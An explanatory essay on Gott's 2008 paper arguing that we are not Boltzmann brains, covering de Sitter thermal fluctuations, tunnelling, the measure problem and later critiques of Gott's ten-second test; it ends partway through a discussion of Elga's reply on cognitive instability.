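# Gott's argument that we are not Boltzmann brains ("I'd Rather See Than Be One")

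## What is a Boltzmann brain, and what did Gott set out to show?

A Boltzmann brain is an observer formed by a random thermal or quantum fluctuation. It is usually short-lived, and its memories record no real past. An ordinary observer, by contrast, arose by evolution after a big bang, as people on Earth presumably did. Boltzmann brains matter to cosmology because the standard model of the universe seems to predict unlimited numbers of them. If they heavily outnumber ordinary observers, it is odd that any of us should be an ordinary observer.

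J. Richard Gott III, an astrophysicist at Princeton, took up this puzzle in his February 2008 paper, *Boltzmann Brains: I'd Rather See Than Be One*. He concluded that the standard model survives. Other physicists have argued that our orderly experience rules out any cosmology full of Boltzmann brains, a claim that readers often wrongly attribute to Gott's paper.

### How empty space could produce a brain

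The standard flat-lambda model describes a universe with flat space and a constant dark energy, lambda. Dark energy is whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. Matter thins out as space grows, but constant dark energy keeps the same density, so it eventually dominates completely. According to Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, the last stars will have gone out and the heaviest black holes will have evaporated after roughly 10^110 years. The universe then approaches de Sitter space, which is empty and expands exponentially, with distances doubling about every 12 billion years.

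De Sitter space has a horizon. Space expands so fast that light setting out from beyond a certain distance never arrives, and each observer sits at the centre of a sphere of radius R = √(3/Λ), about 17 billion light years for the measured value of lambda. In the 1970s Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed that such a horizon has a temperature, much as a black hole's does. A detector drifting freely in de Sitter space registers a faint thermal glow, the Gibbons-Hawking radiation, at

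T = ħc / 2πkR,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. This comes to something like 10^-29 of a degree above absolute zero. A typical photon in the glow has a wavelength comparable to the horizon itself.

Any system with a temperature fluctuates. Its entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements look the same from outside, and is at its maximum in equilibrium. Random fluctuations occasionally lower the entropy by some amount ΔS, with a probability proportional to e^(-ΔS). In *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, Carroll (2017) estimates the drop needed to form a brain. He assumes that a working brain needs at least Avogadro's number of protons and neutrons, which is about a gram of matter. The drop is then the brain's energy divided by the temperature, or about 10^66, so brains appear at a rate of around e^(-10^66). The rate is effectively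 the same per second or per billion years, because the conversion factor is negligible next to an exponent of that size.

The expected number of Boltzmann brains therefore depends on how long the universe lasts. Carroll compares two imaginary universes, each as large as the region we can observe. If the first lasts only about as long as ours has so far, the expected number of Boltzmann brains in it is effectively zero. The second lasts e^(10^122) seconds, long enough to produce about e^(10^122) brains despite the small rate, because subtracting 10^66 from the exponent barely changes it. Both universes contain the same number of ordinary observers, somewhere between 10^11 and a very generous 10^124.

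The standard model sets no end date at all. In flat, infinite space there are infinitely many observers of either kind, so cosmologists usually count within a comoving volume, a region whose boundary stretches along with space. Shimon writes the expected number of brains in such a region as

N ≈ e^(-mc²/kT) × ∫ a³ dt / Vτ,

where m, V and τ are the mass, volume and duration of one brain and a is the factor by which space has stretched. The first term is absurdly small but fixed. The integral grows without limit, both because time goes on and because the region keeps swelling. Ordinary observers get no such help, because galaxies and stars more or less stop forming once dark energy takes over, which leaves a finite number of them per comoving volume. All of this assumes that the glow around a detector fluctuates in the way a box of hot gas does, which is exactly where Gott would object.

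### Where the worry came from

Boltzmann brains are named after Ludwig Boltzmann, though he did not propose them. In the 1890s he was defending a statistical interpretation of the second law of thermodynamics, the rule that entropy does not fall, against the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Zermelo objected that, by a theorem of Henri Poincaré, a closed mechanical system eventually returns arbitrarily close to its starting state, so its entropy cannot rise forever. One of Boltzmann's replies, which he credited to an assistant named Schuetz, was that the universe as a whole might be in equilibrium while we live in the aftermath of a rare, enormous fluctuation.

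Arthur Eddington identified the flaw in this idea in 1931. Large fluctuations are exponentially rarer than small ones. If our surroundings were a fluctuation, and the only requirement were that an observer exist to notice them, we should find barely enough order to support that observer and chaos everywhere else. Richard Feynman later taught the same point to first-year students at Caltech.

A big bang that began in a state of very low entropy made Boltzmann's scenario unnecessary, but the discovery in 1998 that the expansion is accelerating revived it. In 2002, Dyson, Kleban and Susskind's *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant* treated the region inside a de Sitter horizon as a sealed box with a finite temperature and a finite entropy S. Gas packed into one corner of a box spreads out and settles down, but after a time of order e^S it will return to the corner. If the universe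 is such a box, its history must also repeat again and again, and the big bang might itself be one of the recurrences. In 2004, Albrecht and Sorbo's *Can the universe afford inflation?* showed that, on this reckoning, the familiar history of the universe is exponentially less likely than some more random route to the same present day. Under the heading "Boltzmann's Brain", they then took Eddington's reasoning to its limit. The most likely fluctuation that fits everything you know is a single brain, with false memories of telescope data, that forms out of chaos and immediately dissolves back into it. They presented this as a paradox that cosmic inflation, a burst of very fast expansion in the early universe, might resolve.

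Boltzmann had asked whether our whole world is a fluctuation, but the problem had changed by the time Gott wrote. Physicists working on it from 2006 to 2008 mostly accepted that our big bang was real and that we descend from it. They worried instead about the many Boltzmann brains that would form in the future.

### The conflict, premise by premise

Large numbers of Boltzmann brains in the far future are a problem only if we have reason to expect to be among them. For Gott, that reason is the Copernican principle, as he stated it in *Nature* in 1993. Copernicus denied that the Earth has a special place in the universe, and Gott extended the idea to observers. By definition, only a few of the positions that intelligent observers occupy can be special, so yours is probably not one of them. Other authors call this principle typicality or mediocrity.

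Gott first used the principle to predict how long things last. If there is nothing special about when you observe something, there is a 95% chance that you are observing it during the middle 95% of its lifetime. At the start of that period, 2.5% of the lifetime has passed and 97.5% remains, which is 39 times as much; at the end, the proportions are reversed. Its remaining lifetime is therefore probably between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. If the human species is 200,000 years old, it will probably last between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Because Gott had relied on the assumption that he was not special, he could hardly ignore a cosmology in which he was an infinitely rare exception.

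The conflict runs as follows.

1. The universe will expand for ever as de Sitter space.
2. In each comoving volume, that future produces infinitely many Boltzmann brains, against a finite number of ordinary observers.
3. I am a typical observer, in a class that includes the Boltzmann brains.
4. So I should expect, with a probability of essentially one, to be a Boltzmann brain.
5. I am not a Boltzmann brain.

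This is not strictly a contradiction, because an ordinary observer could be a fluke. But a theory is in trouble if it makes the people who invented it infinitely improbable, so most people who worked on the problem looked for an assumption to give up.

Some physicists rejected the assumption that the universe will last forever. Don Page argued in 2006 that our universe is likely to decay within about 20 billion years. In such a decay, a bubble of a different kind of vacuum appears somewhere and spreads at close to the speed of light, destroying whatever it meets. Page got this figure by calculating how quickly the universe must decay to keep the number of Boltzmann brains finite. If bubbles appear too rarely, space expands faster than they can destroy it, so the surviving volume grows without limit and produces infinitely many Boltzmann brains. Such a decay is a drastic thing to postulate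 to solve a counting problem, and there was no independent evidence for it.

Paul Steinhardt and Neil Turok's cyclic model, proposed in 2002 for other reasons, also removes the endless future, because its era of dark energy ends in a contraction and a new bang. Steven Carlip argued more cautiously in 2007 that even an extremely slow drift in the constants of nature could drastically change the number of Boltzmann brains, so we should be wary of conclusions that depend on knowing the exact physics of the remotest future.

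A second group disputed how observers should be counted. Many cosmologists think that inflation, once started, never stops everywhere and keeps producing new universes. There are then infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains, and the ratio between them depends on the order in which one counts. The lack of an agreed order is called the measure problem. Raphael Bousso and Ben Freivogel found that the brains outnumber ordinary observers if one counts across the whole multiverse from outside, and recommended counting only what lies within reach of a single observer. Andrei Linde found nearly the reverse, that the local count has a Boltzmann brain problem unless vacuums decay fast enough, while some ways of weighting the whole multiverse by volume do not. Alexander Vilenkin relied on the ordinary observers in newly formed universes to outnumber the brains. Six months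 after Gott's paper, De Simone, Guth, Linde and colleagues (2008), in *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse*, treated the brains as a test that any proposed measure must pass. This is a reasonable way to discard bad measures, but it cannot show that we are typical because it assumes that we are.

James Hartle and Mark Srednicki rejected the assumption of typicality itself, arguing that we have no evidence that we were picked at random from anything.

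Gott accepted that the universe has an endless future and that we should expect to be typical observers, and he remained confident that he was an ordinary observer. He denied that Boltzmann brains exist in the numbers the argument needs. He argued that the thermal brains of de Sitter space are observer-dependent, present in one observer's description and absent from another's, and so not real. Brains that form by tunnelling, a quantum jump that leaves a lasting mass behind, are real, but ordinary observers outnumber them by an infinite factor. He added that no Boltzmann brain can be relied on to last another ten seconds, as he had just done. He ends his abstract by calling the standard flat-lambda model "safe".

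The title summarizes the main argument. It adapts a line from Gelett Burgess's 1895 nonsense poem "The Purple Cow", whose speaker has never seen a purple cow, never hopes to see one, and would "rather see than be" one. Gott closes the paper with the same verse, changing the cow to a Boltzmann brain. In his account, the verse describes the physics almost literally, because an observer in de Sitter space might very rarely see a thermal Boltzmann brain, but nobody could be one.

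Gott posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv, and no journal appears to have published it. Two years later, Srednicki and Hartle (2010) cited it in *The Xerographic Distribution* by its preprint number alone, although they gave journal details for their own *Are We Typical?*.

### Is the future still endless?

In 2008, few people had observational reasons to question the endless de Sitter future in the argument. That has changed since the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey run from a telescope in Arizona, began publishing its maps. DESI measures cosmic distances using a standard length that sound waves in the early universe left in the spacing of galaxies. Taken alone, these distances are fully consistent with constant dark energy, as *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 joint power spectrum and bispectrum analysis* (2026) notes. But when cosmologists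 combine them with measurements of the big bang's afterglow and of exploding stars, or supernovae, the data favour dark energy that has been weakening.

The strength of that preference depends on which supernova sample is used. With DESI's second data release, it at first ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations across three samples. A reanalysis of the sample that gave 4.2 lowered the figure to 3.2. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, merged two of the samples into a set of 2,884 supernovae and found 3.3, but their Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for extra flexibility, showed only a weak preference for change. Physicists usually require five standard deviations before they announce a discovery.

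These results cast doubt on the endless de Sitter future but don't refute it, and because they describe dark energy's past, any forecast depends on a model. Ngo (2026), in *Principle of no paradoxical Universe*, distinguishes three outcomes: dark energy recovers and the expansion goes on as before, it fades towards zero and the universe coasts for ever, or it turns negative and everything collapses, which in one illustrative model happens when the universe is about 35 billion years old. Only the collapse would clearly remove Gott's problem. Shimon argues that even in a coasting universe, brains that arise from quantum uncertainty would eventually outnumber us.

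## Do the Boltzmann brains of empty space exist, and how many are there?

In *Boltzmann Brains*, Gott (2008) needs separate arguments for two kinds of brain. He regards thermal brains as unreal, but accepts that tunnelled brains are real and argues that they are outnumbered.

### Seeing a brain that is not there

Gott starts in a universe with no dark energy, which expands for ever, thins out and cools towards absolute zero. Nobody, he says, would worry about brains forming there. Yet an atom accelerating steadily through this cold, empty space would warm up. Light from part of space never catches up with it, so the atom has a horizon, and with the horizon comes a thermal glow called Unruh radiation, after the physicist William Unruh. Its temperature is

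T = ħa / 2πck,

where a is the acceleration. The effect is tiny: an acceleration equal to gravity at the Earth's surface gives about 4 × 10^-20 of a degree. An atom that drifts past without accelerating registers nothing at all.

The total energy density is zero for both atoms. For the accelerated atom, this zero is the sum of the positive energy of a bath of thermal particles and an equal amount of negative energy in the background. An atom with a different acceleration has a different horizon, so the energy is split differently and the particles are different.

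A thermal bath fluctuates, so an observer who accelerated for ever would eventually come across a Boltzmann brain. Gott thinks that brain would not have existed if nobody had accelerated through. He compares its existence to the time order of two distant events in special relativity. Observers in relative motion can disagree about which event came first, so physicists conclude that there is no fact about the order. Gott counts as real only what all observers agree on. They all agree that the accelerated atom jumped to a higher energy level, so he considers the photon it absorbed real, but not the photons that no detector absorbed.

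In de Sitter space, observers detect thermal radiation even without accelerating. The vacuum there is the same for every freely drifting observer, whatever their velocity, so unlike a thermal bath it has no state of rest. Each observer finds the radiation at rest relative to herself, and a compensating background again accounts for the difference. Two observers who pass each other at speed therefore detect different photons. A brain requires an extremely unlikely arrangement of particles, and if one observer's radiation happens to contain that arrangement, the other's will not.

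Suppose the first observer sees a brain waving at him and takes a picture. The second observer sees the photograph but no brain. Even the photographer has little reason to believe the brain was real. A pattern of light that looks like a waving brain takes far less energy to produce than a brain does and is far more likely to arise by chance, so nearly every observer who seems to see a waving brain sees only the light. Gott compares this to a library of books typed at random by monkeys. If the first half of one book matches *Hamlet*, the second half will still most likely be nonsense.

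Gott does not dismiss black hole radiation in this way, because a black hole's horizon is the same for everyone. Far from the hole, the radiation carries energy away, and the hole loses mass whether or not anybody detects the photons. The radiation of de Sitter space leaves no such trace unless a detector records it. Gott concludes that he might see a thermal brain but could not be one.

The physics here is mostly standard. The controversial step is the rule that whatever observers disagree about is unreal. The rule is easy to accept for photons, but a brain is supposed to have its own point of view, so if it were thinking, it would be one of the observers whose agreement the rule requires.

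### Can a thinking brain fail to exist?

Davenport and Olum (2010), in *Are there Boltzmann brains in the vacuum?*, raised the worry about Boltzmann brains in a cold, flat universe, where Gott thought nobody would worry about them. The vacuum of all space contains no observers. But quantum mechanics also allows us to describe one region by itself. The vacuum is then a sum over every state the region could be in, each paired with a state of everything outside. One term in that sum has a brain in the region, thinking exactly what you are thinking now. If the squared size of the term is the probability that the brain is there, infinite empty space contains infinitely many such brains. The de Sitter vacuum contains them at practically the same rate.

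Davenport and Olum acknowledge a reason one might exclude these brains. A vacuum brain can never send a lasting signal, because the space around it would then no longer be vacuum, so its thoughts can't affect anything. It also can't decohere, which would mean leaving traces in its surroundings that permanently separate one quantum possibility from another. They compare this reason with Gott's. Someone who looks only inside the region finds a brain, but someone who considers the whole vacuum does not.

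But the same reasoning would exclude an ordinary person in a perfectly sealed box, whose thoughts also could not affect anything outside. It would be strange if closing the lid removed that person from the reference class, the set of observers among whom you assume you are typical. Excluding vacuum brains also seems to contradict Descartes. Part of the vacuum state is a brain thinking "I think, therefore I am", and anyone who denies that this brain is real has to say that this "Boltzmann Descartes" is wrong.

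Davenport and Olum's next objection concerns Gott's trust in detectors. Suppose an apparatus examines a whole region, finds a brain there and supplies the energy to make it permanent. Everyone can then agree that the brain exists. But it may have had many thoughts before the measurement, and whether those thoughts were real would depend on something that happened later. Davenport and Olum concede that this may be no worse than the case of an electron's spin, whose direction a later measurement can also settle.

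They show why the question matters with another thought experiment, in which a thousand computers each simulate a human mind inside a quantum interference experiment and then run backwards until no trace remains. Asking whether such a computation took place is normally meaningless, like asking which of two slits an electron went through. But suppose ten ordinary computers also simulate minds, and you know that you are one of the 1,010 simulated minds. Anthropic reasoning can't give the odds that you are in an interference experiment without knowing how many of the erased computations count, and quantum mechanics does not settle that. The odds are 100 to 1 if all of them count and 50 to 1 if half do. If none count, you are certainly in an ordinary computer.

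Davenport and Olum were not entirely satisfied with either including or excluding vacuum brains. On this evidence, Gott's rule looks like a defensible convention about whom to count, but he would need more to show that the brains do not exist.

### A vacuum in which nothing happens

Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on disagreement between observers. They argued that the de Sitter vacuum is stationary, meaning that it does not change over time, so brains cannot form in it.

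In *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum*, Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2015) distinguish three meanings of "fluctuation". The molecules in a box of gas move about, and very occasionally they gather in a corner. A quantum system gives varying results if someone measures it repeatedly. A quantum system in its lowest energy state has a spread of possible positions, although the state itself never changes. They argue that the de Sitter vacuum has only this unchanging spread, even though it has a temperature. A detector would register thermal particles if someone put it there in a state far from equilibrium, ready to record, but the vacuum contains no such detector. One left there would itself reach equilibrium and stop evolving.

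In this account, Gott's photographer is a visitor who brings the necessary equipment. Like Gott, Boddy and colleagues contrast de Sitter space with a black hole, but for a different reason. A black hole evaporates, so it is not stationary, and a detector orbiting it keeps registering particles at a slowly rising temperature.

Our universe is not yet in the vacuum state, but according to the "cosmic no-hair" theorems, disturbances leave through the horizon and do not return. This takes billions of years, which is so much shorter than the waiting time for a brain that only a small, finite number of brains could form in that time.

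The argument depends on which version of quantum mechanics is correct. Boddy and colleagues assume the many-worlds version, in which the quantum state is all there is and never collapses. If it collapses spontaneously at random, they expect real fluctuations even in equilibrium. The Bohmian version, in which the quantum state guides particles or fields that always have a definite configuration, is more favourable to the argument. Goldstein, Struyve and Tumulka (2015), in *The Bohmian Approach to the Problems of Cosmological Quantum Fluctuations*, calculated for a simple field that the configuration freezes at late times in de Sitter space, much as the electron in an undisturbed hydrogen atom sits still in the same theory. A frozen brain cannot think, but if an arrangement of matter that merely encodes memories counted as an observer, an extremely large universe would contain some by chance,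 and they would last for ever.

The argument also needs an infinite-dimensional state space, one with no limit on the number of independent states, because otherwise disturbances cannot leave permanently. Some physicists hold that everything beyond the horizon is only another description of information on the horizon, which can hold about e^(10^122) states. The universe would then resemble the sealed box of Dyson, Kleban and Susskind, and brains would form after all. Boddy and colleagues accept this, but add that the state space would again be infinite if our vacuum could decay into one with no dark energy, as string theory may allow.

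Even if both assumptions hold, people can disagree about what "happens" in an unchanging quantum state. Seth Lloyd pointed out that an oscillator in its lowest state can be described by a set of histories in which it swings back and forth. These histories are decoherent, meaning they do not interfere with one another, which is the usual condition for giving them probabilities. The same method gives histories of the de Sitter vacuum in which brains form. Boddy and colleagues reply that one can equally well choose histories in which nothing changes, and that the number of observers in the universe should not depend on the choice. Carroll adds that, by Lloyd's criterion, brains would form even in flat space at zero temperature, which are the brains that Davenport and Olum could not decide about. Boddy and colleagues conjecture that only events that make the quantum state branch should count,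 given an objective division between a system and its environment.

Carroll also reports Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel's point that the thermal, unchanging description of a region leaves out everything beyond it. Many different states of the whole universe give the same description of the region, and in some of those states the region contains real, changing observers on separate branches. The 2014 paper had already partly addressed this by working from the full vacuum state, in which the two sides of the horizon do not interact. Carroll thinks it unlikely that cosmic evolution would produce a state with such observers, but he considers both this point and Lloyd's worth further study. Gott's conclusion about thermal brains therefore has better support than his own argument gave it, though that support is conditional.

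Shimon recently proposed eliminating the brains by describing the same universe differently, with static space and growing masses. In this description, brains become exponentially less likely to form as they get heavier, so the expected number over all time is far below one. But Shimon also holds that no observation could distinguish the two descriptions, and a change of description should not change the number of brains.

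### Brains that leave a mass behind

Gott accepts that tunnelling can make a brain that all observers agree exists. Space jumps to a new state that contains an extra mass, in his example about 10 kilograms arranged as a brain. The brain may fall apart at once, but the mass remains and bends the space around it. He estimates the average wait for such a brain at about exp(4 × 10^69), a number so large that the choice of time unit makes no practical difference.

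Momentary brains are far more common than lasting ones. For a one-kilogram brain, Davenport and Olum give a probability of about exp(-10^50) for a vacuum fluctuation that lasts a tenth of a second, and exp(-10^69) for a lasting object. The size of each exponent is the brain's energy multiplied by a time and divided by ħ. That time is a tenth of a second for the fluctuation and about 10^11 years for the lasting object, a figure that comes from the expansion rate of de Sitter space.

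These figures make Gott's division between thermal and tunnelled brains less clear. His waiting time for a thermal brain, exp(10^50), matches the figure for momentary fluctuations. But as Olum, Upadhyay and Vilenkin (2021) note in *Black holes and up-tunneling suppress Boltzmann brains*, exp(-10^69) is also the chance of finding a one-kilogram object in a thermal bath at the de Sitter temperature, because the two calculations use the same formula. Carroll's estimate for a one-gram brain uses it too. Many of the "thermal" brains that worry cosmologists may therefore be the ones Gott calls tunnelled and accepts as real. If so, his argument needs ordinary observers to outnumber them.

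Gott considers what else tunnelling can make, including a region of inflating space. This could be a bubble larger than the horizon, or a small region that looks like a black hole from outside and expands on the far side of a wormhole. Gott estimates that a 10-kilogram small region is about as likely to form as a 10-kilogram brain. The brain adds one observer, while the inflating region keeps growing and produces infinitely many universes like ours, with infinitely many ordinary observers. Any finite difference between the two tunnelling rates is therefore irrelevant.

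Alexander Vilenkin had already proposed a count of this kind, but Gott thought it was biased against Boltzmann brains. The new universes also end as de Sitter space, where infinitely many thermal brains should form. Vilenkin excluded these brains because they arise from equilibrium, yet he gave a weight of one to the original brain, which arose in the same way. Gott instead excludes the later thermal brains on the grounds that they are observer-dependent and never existed, so his second argument relies on his first.

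The later de Sitter space will also produce infinitely many tunnelled brains, which Gott regards as real. He leaves them out because each needs a further tunnelling event and should be counted under that event. This is consistent, since every observer is counted once, under the latest tunnelling event in its history. But if one counts everything that ever happens in the inflating region, there are infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many brains, and the ratio is undefined. Gott's question about Vilenkin's count, where one should stop if delay does not matter, also applies to his own.

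Gott also needs inflation to end in ordinary universes without further tunnelling. For this he relied on Andrei Linde's chaotic inflation, in which the field φ that drives inflation rolls down a smooth slope. In 2007, data from the WMAP satellite fitted the simple case in which the field's energy is proportional to φ². Observations by the Planck satellite and the BICEP/Keck telescopes at the South Pole have since ruled that case out, because it predicts gravitational waves from inflation several times stronger than the data allow. Flatter slopes still fit, and a field can roll down those without tunnelling too, so ruling out the φ² case does not defeat his argument.

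The usual case for endless inflation on a slope like φ² treats the field's quantum spread as a series of real jumps, some of them uphill. Boddy and colleagues argue that no such jumps occur, so the field rolls down and inflation ends. They also deny that a settled vacuum tunnels up to a higher energy. If they are right, Gott loses the inflating regions, so he cannot simply add their argument to his own. But he also no longer needs those regions, because a vacuum in which nothing happens does not produce brains by tunnelling either.

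If tunnelling does occur, Gott's count is one proposed answer to the measure problem. In 2021 Olum and colleagues still knew of no principle for choosing the right measure. Cosmologists mainly rule out measures that make false predictions. For example, counting everything up to a fixed time gives so much weight to newly formed universes that the big bang's afterglow should be much hotter than it is.

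In their 2021 paper, Olum and colleagues use the scale-factor measure, in which brains and observers are counted only until space has stretched by a given factor, and that factor is then allowed to grow without limit. De Simone and colleagues had shown that this measure gives a finite ratio of brains to ordinary observers. The ratio is roughly the rate at which brains form divided by the rate at which their vacuum decays. Olum and colleagues argue that small black holes count towards the decay because they remove space from the vacuum. The lightest, at the Planck mass of about 20 micrograms, should form much more often than anything as heavy as a brain. Small inflating regions may also add to the decay, but the rate at which they form is a conjecture, and no classical process could produce them.

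This result prevents only lasting brains from outnumbering ordinary observers. The formula that gives exp(-10^69) for a kilogram gives roughly exp(-10^61) for a black hole of the Planck mass. That is far faster than the rate for lasting brains, but far slower than the exp(-10^50) for momentary ones. Unless our vacuum decays much faster in some other way, ordinary observers are in the majority only if vacuum brains do not belong in the count.

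## Does waiting ten seconds show that you are not a Boltzmann brain?

Gott's third argument would exclude Boltzmann brains from the count however they form. It starts from the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which we question an entity by typed messages and regard it as intelligent if we cannot tell its answers from a human being's. Gott sees that this test threatens his position, because an observer in de Sitter space might, very rarely, come across a thermal brain that answers 20 questions sensibly. The record of its answers is real even by Gott's strict rule, because everyone can read it, so he needs another reason to deny that the brain was an intelligent observer.

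Gott replies that we should ask a 21st question. Brains that give 21 good answers are exponentially rarer than brains that give 20. If you are not special among the observers who have just heard 20 good answers, the brain you are questioning will most likely vanish or talk nonsense next, just as monkeys that have typed half of *Hamlet* will most likely type gibberish next. The same holds after any number of questions, and Turing's test lets the questioner keep asking, so the brain fails the test.

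Gott then applies the test to himself. If infinitely many future brains share every memory he has up to this moment, and he is typical, he should be one of them. He announces that he will wait ten seconds, counts to ten, and finds that he is still there. A random brain with his memories would almost certainly not have lasted that long, so he concludes that he is an ordinary observer.

### Does a short life disqualify an observer?

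Gott concludes from this reasoning that Boltzmann brains are not intelligent observers and that he is not a Boltzmann brain. The first conclusion would be more useful to him, because it would remove all Boltzmann brains from the reference class.

It is also hard to defend, because a brain that fails the 21st question may still have been thinking during the first 20. A person who dies halfway through a conversation was an intelligent observer until then. Gott's definition of an intelligent observer requires self-consciousness, abstract reasoning and the ability to ask questions such as "Am I an ordinary observer or a Boltzmann Brain?", but it sets no minimum lifespan. Earlier in the paper, he says that most Boltzmann brains make only one observation before they expire, and that this does not matter because their observations would still dominate the total.

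He applies the test to tunnelled brains too, so even a brain whose existence everyone accepts might not count as an observer. But he makes an exception for a whole solar system that forms by tunnelling and in which life then evolves. Its inhabitants could go on answering questions, so he would call them ordinary observers. Gott seems to care about lasting competence. That is a reasonable thing to want from a conversation partner, but it is less clear why it should determine which observers you might have been.

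### Resetting the clock

The claim that Gott himself is not a Boltzmann brain has a different problem. When he reaches ten, his evidence is that he remembers counting, and a brain could form at that very moment with the same memory. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel made this objection in 2015. A sceptic can always ask whether you came into existence just now, with a false memory of having counted to ten. If you appeal to the memory, you assume what the test was supposed to establish. Silver (2026), in *Beyond Popular Science*, makes the same objection and adds that the test depends on a single observer persisting throughout the count, whereas a fluctuation need only produce someone who believes that they persisted.

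This kind of circularity is easy to fall into. In *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) point out that arguments about Boltzmann brains depend, often implicitly, on arguments about the second law, the low-entropy beginning of the universe and the reliability of experimental data.

The physicist Max Tegmark proposed a variant of the test in his 2014 book *Our Mathematical Universe*. He tells readers to examine their memories. For every set of false memories that could pass for real ones, there are vastly more sets that contain a few absurdities, such as remembering Beethoven's Fifth Symphony as static. A Boltzmann brain that searched its memory should therefore find more and more nonsense, and then dissolve. He concludes that if you are still reading, you are not one. The sceptic can again reply that a brain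 could form with the impression that it had just finished the search and found everything in order. But Tegmark's version has an advantage over Gott's because it relies partly on how coherent your experience is at a single moment, which you can consider without trusting a memory of ten seconds ago.

Carroll presents the dispute as a conversation between a scientist who worries about Boltzmann brains and a less worried colleague. The colleague points out that he has arms and legs. The worrier answers that larger fluctuations can include those too, and that most observers with arms and legs in such a universe would still be fluctuations. The colleague then offers a test that Carroll traces to Feynman. If the microwave background in his telescope were a chance arrangement of photons, it should be gone when he looks again. He waits a second and finds it still there. The worrier replies that nearly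 all the observers who believe they have just waited and looked again are also random fluctuations, and that this belief is part of the fluctuation. He can account for any further evidence in the same way, by including it in the description of the fluctuation.

### The starting odds

Schwitzgebel's other objection would apply even if memory were perfectly reliable. Gott considers how unlikely a Boltzmann brain is to survive for ten seconds, but not how unlikely you were to be an ordinary observer in the first place if Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers.

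Suppose there are a million Boltzmann brains for every ordinary observer, and that one brain in a thousand lasts the ten seconds. Before the test, the odds are a million to one that you are a brain. Afterwards, a thousand brains remain for every ordinary observer, so the odds are still a thousand to one. Lasting ten seconds is therefore evidence that you are an ordinary observer, but far too little to show that you are one.

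Schwitzgebel himself imagines a more extreme ratio, with a googolplex of Boltzmann brains for every ordinary observer. A googol is 10^100, and a googolplex is a 1 followed by a googol of zeros. If one brain in a googol survives the ten seconds, the test removes only 100 of those zeros, so you should still be virtually certain that you are a Boltzmann brain.

Even with a physical estimate of the survival rate, the test does not show that you are not a Boltzmann brain. By the formula for momentary brains, a one-kilogram brain lasting ten seconds has a probability of about exp(-10^52), so only about that fraction of momentary brains would pass Gott's test. But in Carroll's long-lived universe, brains outnumber ordinary observers by about e^(10^122) to one. Counting only the brains that pass subtracts about 10^52 from the exponent 10^122, so they still outnumber ordinary observers by about e^(10^122)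 to one.

In Gott's version of the problem, the ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers is infinite, so if any positive fraction of the brains survive ten seconds, infinitely many pass the test for each ordinary observer who does. The test is therefore too weak to replace Gott's other arguments, that the thermal brains are unreal because they are observer-dependent and that inflation produces more ordinary observers than tunnelling produces brains. It is also unnecessary if those arguments hold.

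This objection assumes that your starting odds of being each kind of observer should match the relative numbers of each kind. Some philosophers reject that assumption, but Gott can't easily do so, because it follows from his Copernican principle.

### Survival as a failed prediction

Davenport and Olum apply almost the same test, with a wait of one second, to the theory that predicts the brains, and they reach a different conclusion. If the theory is true, you are almost certainly a momentary fluctuation, so it predicts that you will vanish within the next second. You do not vanish, so the prediction is badly wrong. Because nobody could observe their own disappearance, they offer another version, in which the theory predicts that your observations are coherent only by chance and will not remain so.

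This reading avoids the problem of the starting odds. In the example with a million brains, a randomly chosen observer has about a one in a thousand chance of surviving the count. In a universe without Boltzmann brains, survival is practically certain. Surviving therefore favours a universe without Boltzmann brains by about a thousand to one. If you are in the universe with a million of them, however, you are probably still a Boltzmann brain even after surviving the count.

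The waiting test does not fully escape the false-memory objection. You can say that a prediction failed only if you remember making it and remember the time that has passed since. A brain that had just formed with those memories would also believe that the prediction had failed. The version about coherence does better, because you can immediately compare your present experience with what the theory leads you to expect. Davenport and Olum note that most Boltzmann brains would not have observations that agree with the theory that predicts them. They decline to consider brains that arise under some other, unknown theory and falsely believe in this one, because nobody could list all such theories.

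The comparison still depends on the reference class. Coherent experience is rare among all the brains in the universe, but every brain whose experience exactly matches yours has it, along with the memory of counting to ten. Although Davenport and Olum describe this class of exact matches as sufficient for their purposes, the present coherence of your experience can't be surprising within it. Their argument is better than Gott's, but it works best with a broader class than the one they start from, and waiting ten seconds adds very little.

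### Can you believe that you are a Boltzmann brain?

Carroll agrees with the worrier in his dialogue that no observation can settle the matter. He rejects theories that predict large numbers of Boltzmann brains because they are "cognitively unstable", a term he takes from the philosopher David Albert. If you conclude from physics that you are probably a random fluctuation, then your knowledge of physics, including the data and reasoning behind that conclusion, is probably random too. The theory could be true, but you could not have good reasons to believe it.

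Carroll therefore recommends giving such theories a prior probability of zero, or very close to it. He applies this to the whole cosmology, not just to the idea that you are a Boltzmann brain. Accepting the cosmology but exempting yourself would favour observers with accurate memories, when nobody can check from the inside whether they are one. Carroll admits that his case is partly pragmatic. We can't do science while doubting all our evidence, but that isn't evidence about what the universe contains.

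Elga (2025) argues in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* that the instability is an illusion. It seems to arise because, if you conclude that you are a brain, you lose your reason for thinking so. If you then conclude that you are not, you should trust the cosmologists, who say that brains dominate, and so you should think that you are one after all.

Elga compares this with a simpler case. You swallow a pill that you think is aspirin, then read on the bottle's label that it contains Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. You seem unable either to believe the label or to dismiss it. What you should think depends on how likely you were to see those words under each possible explanation. Suppose you were already certain that the bottle was correctly labelled and that only Labelscramble could make you misread it. Then, even without assuming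 that you read the label correctly, you could conclude that you had taken Labelscramble, because you could not otherwise have seen its name on a bottle of aspirin.

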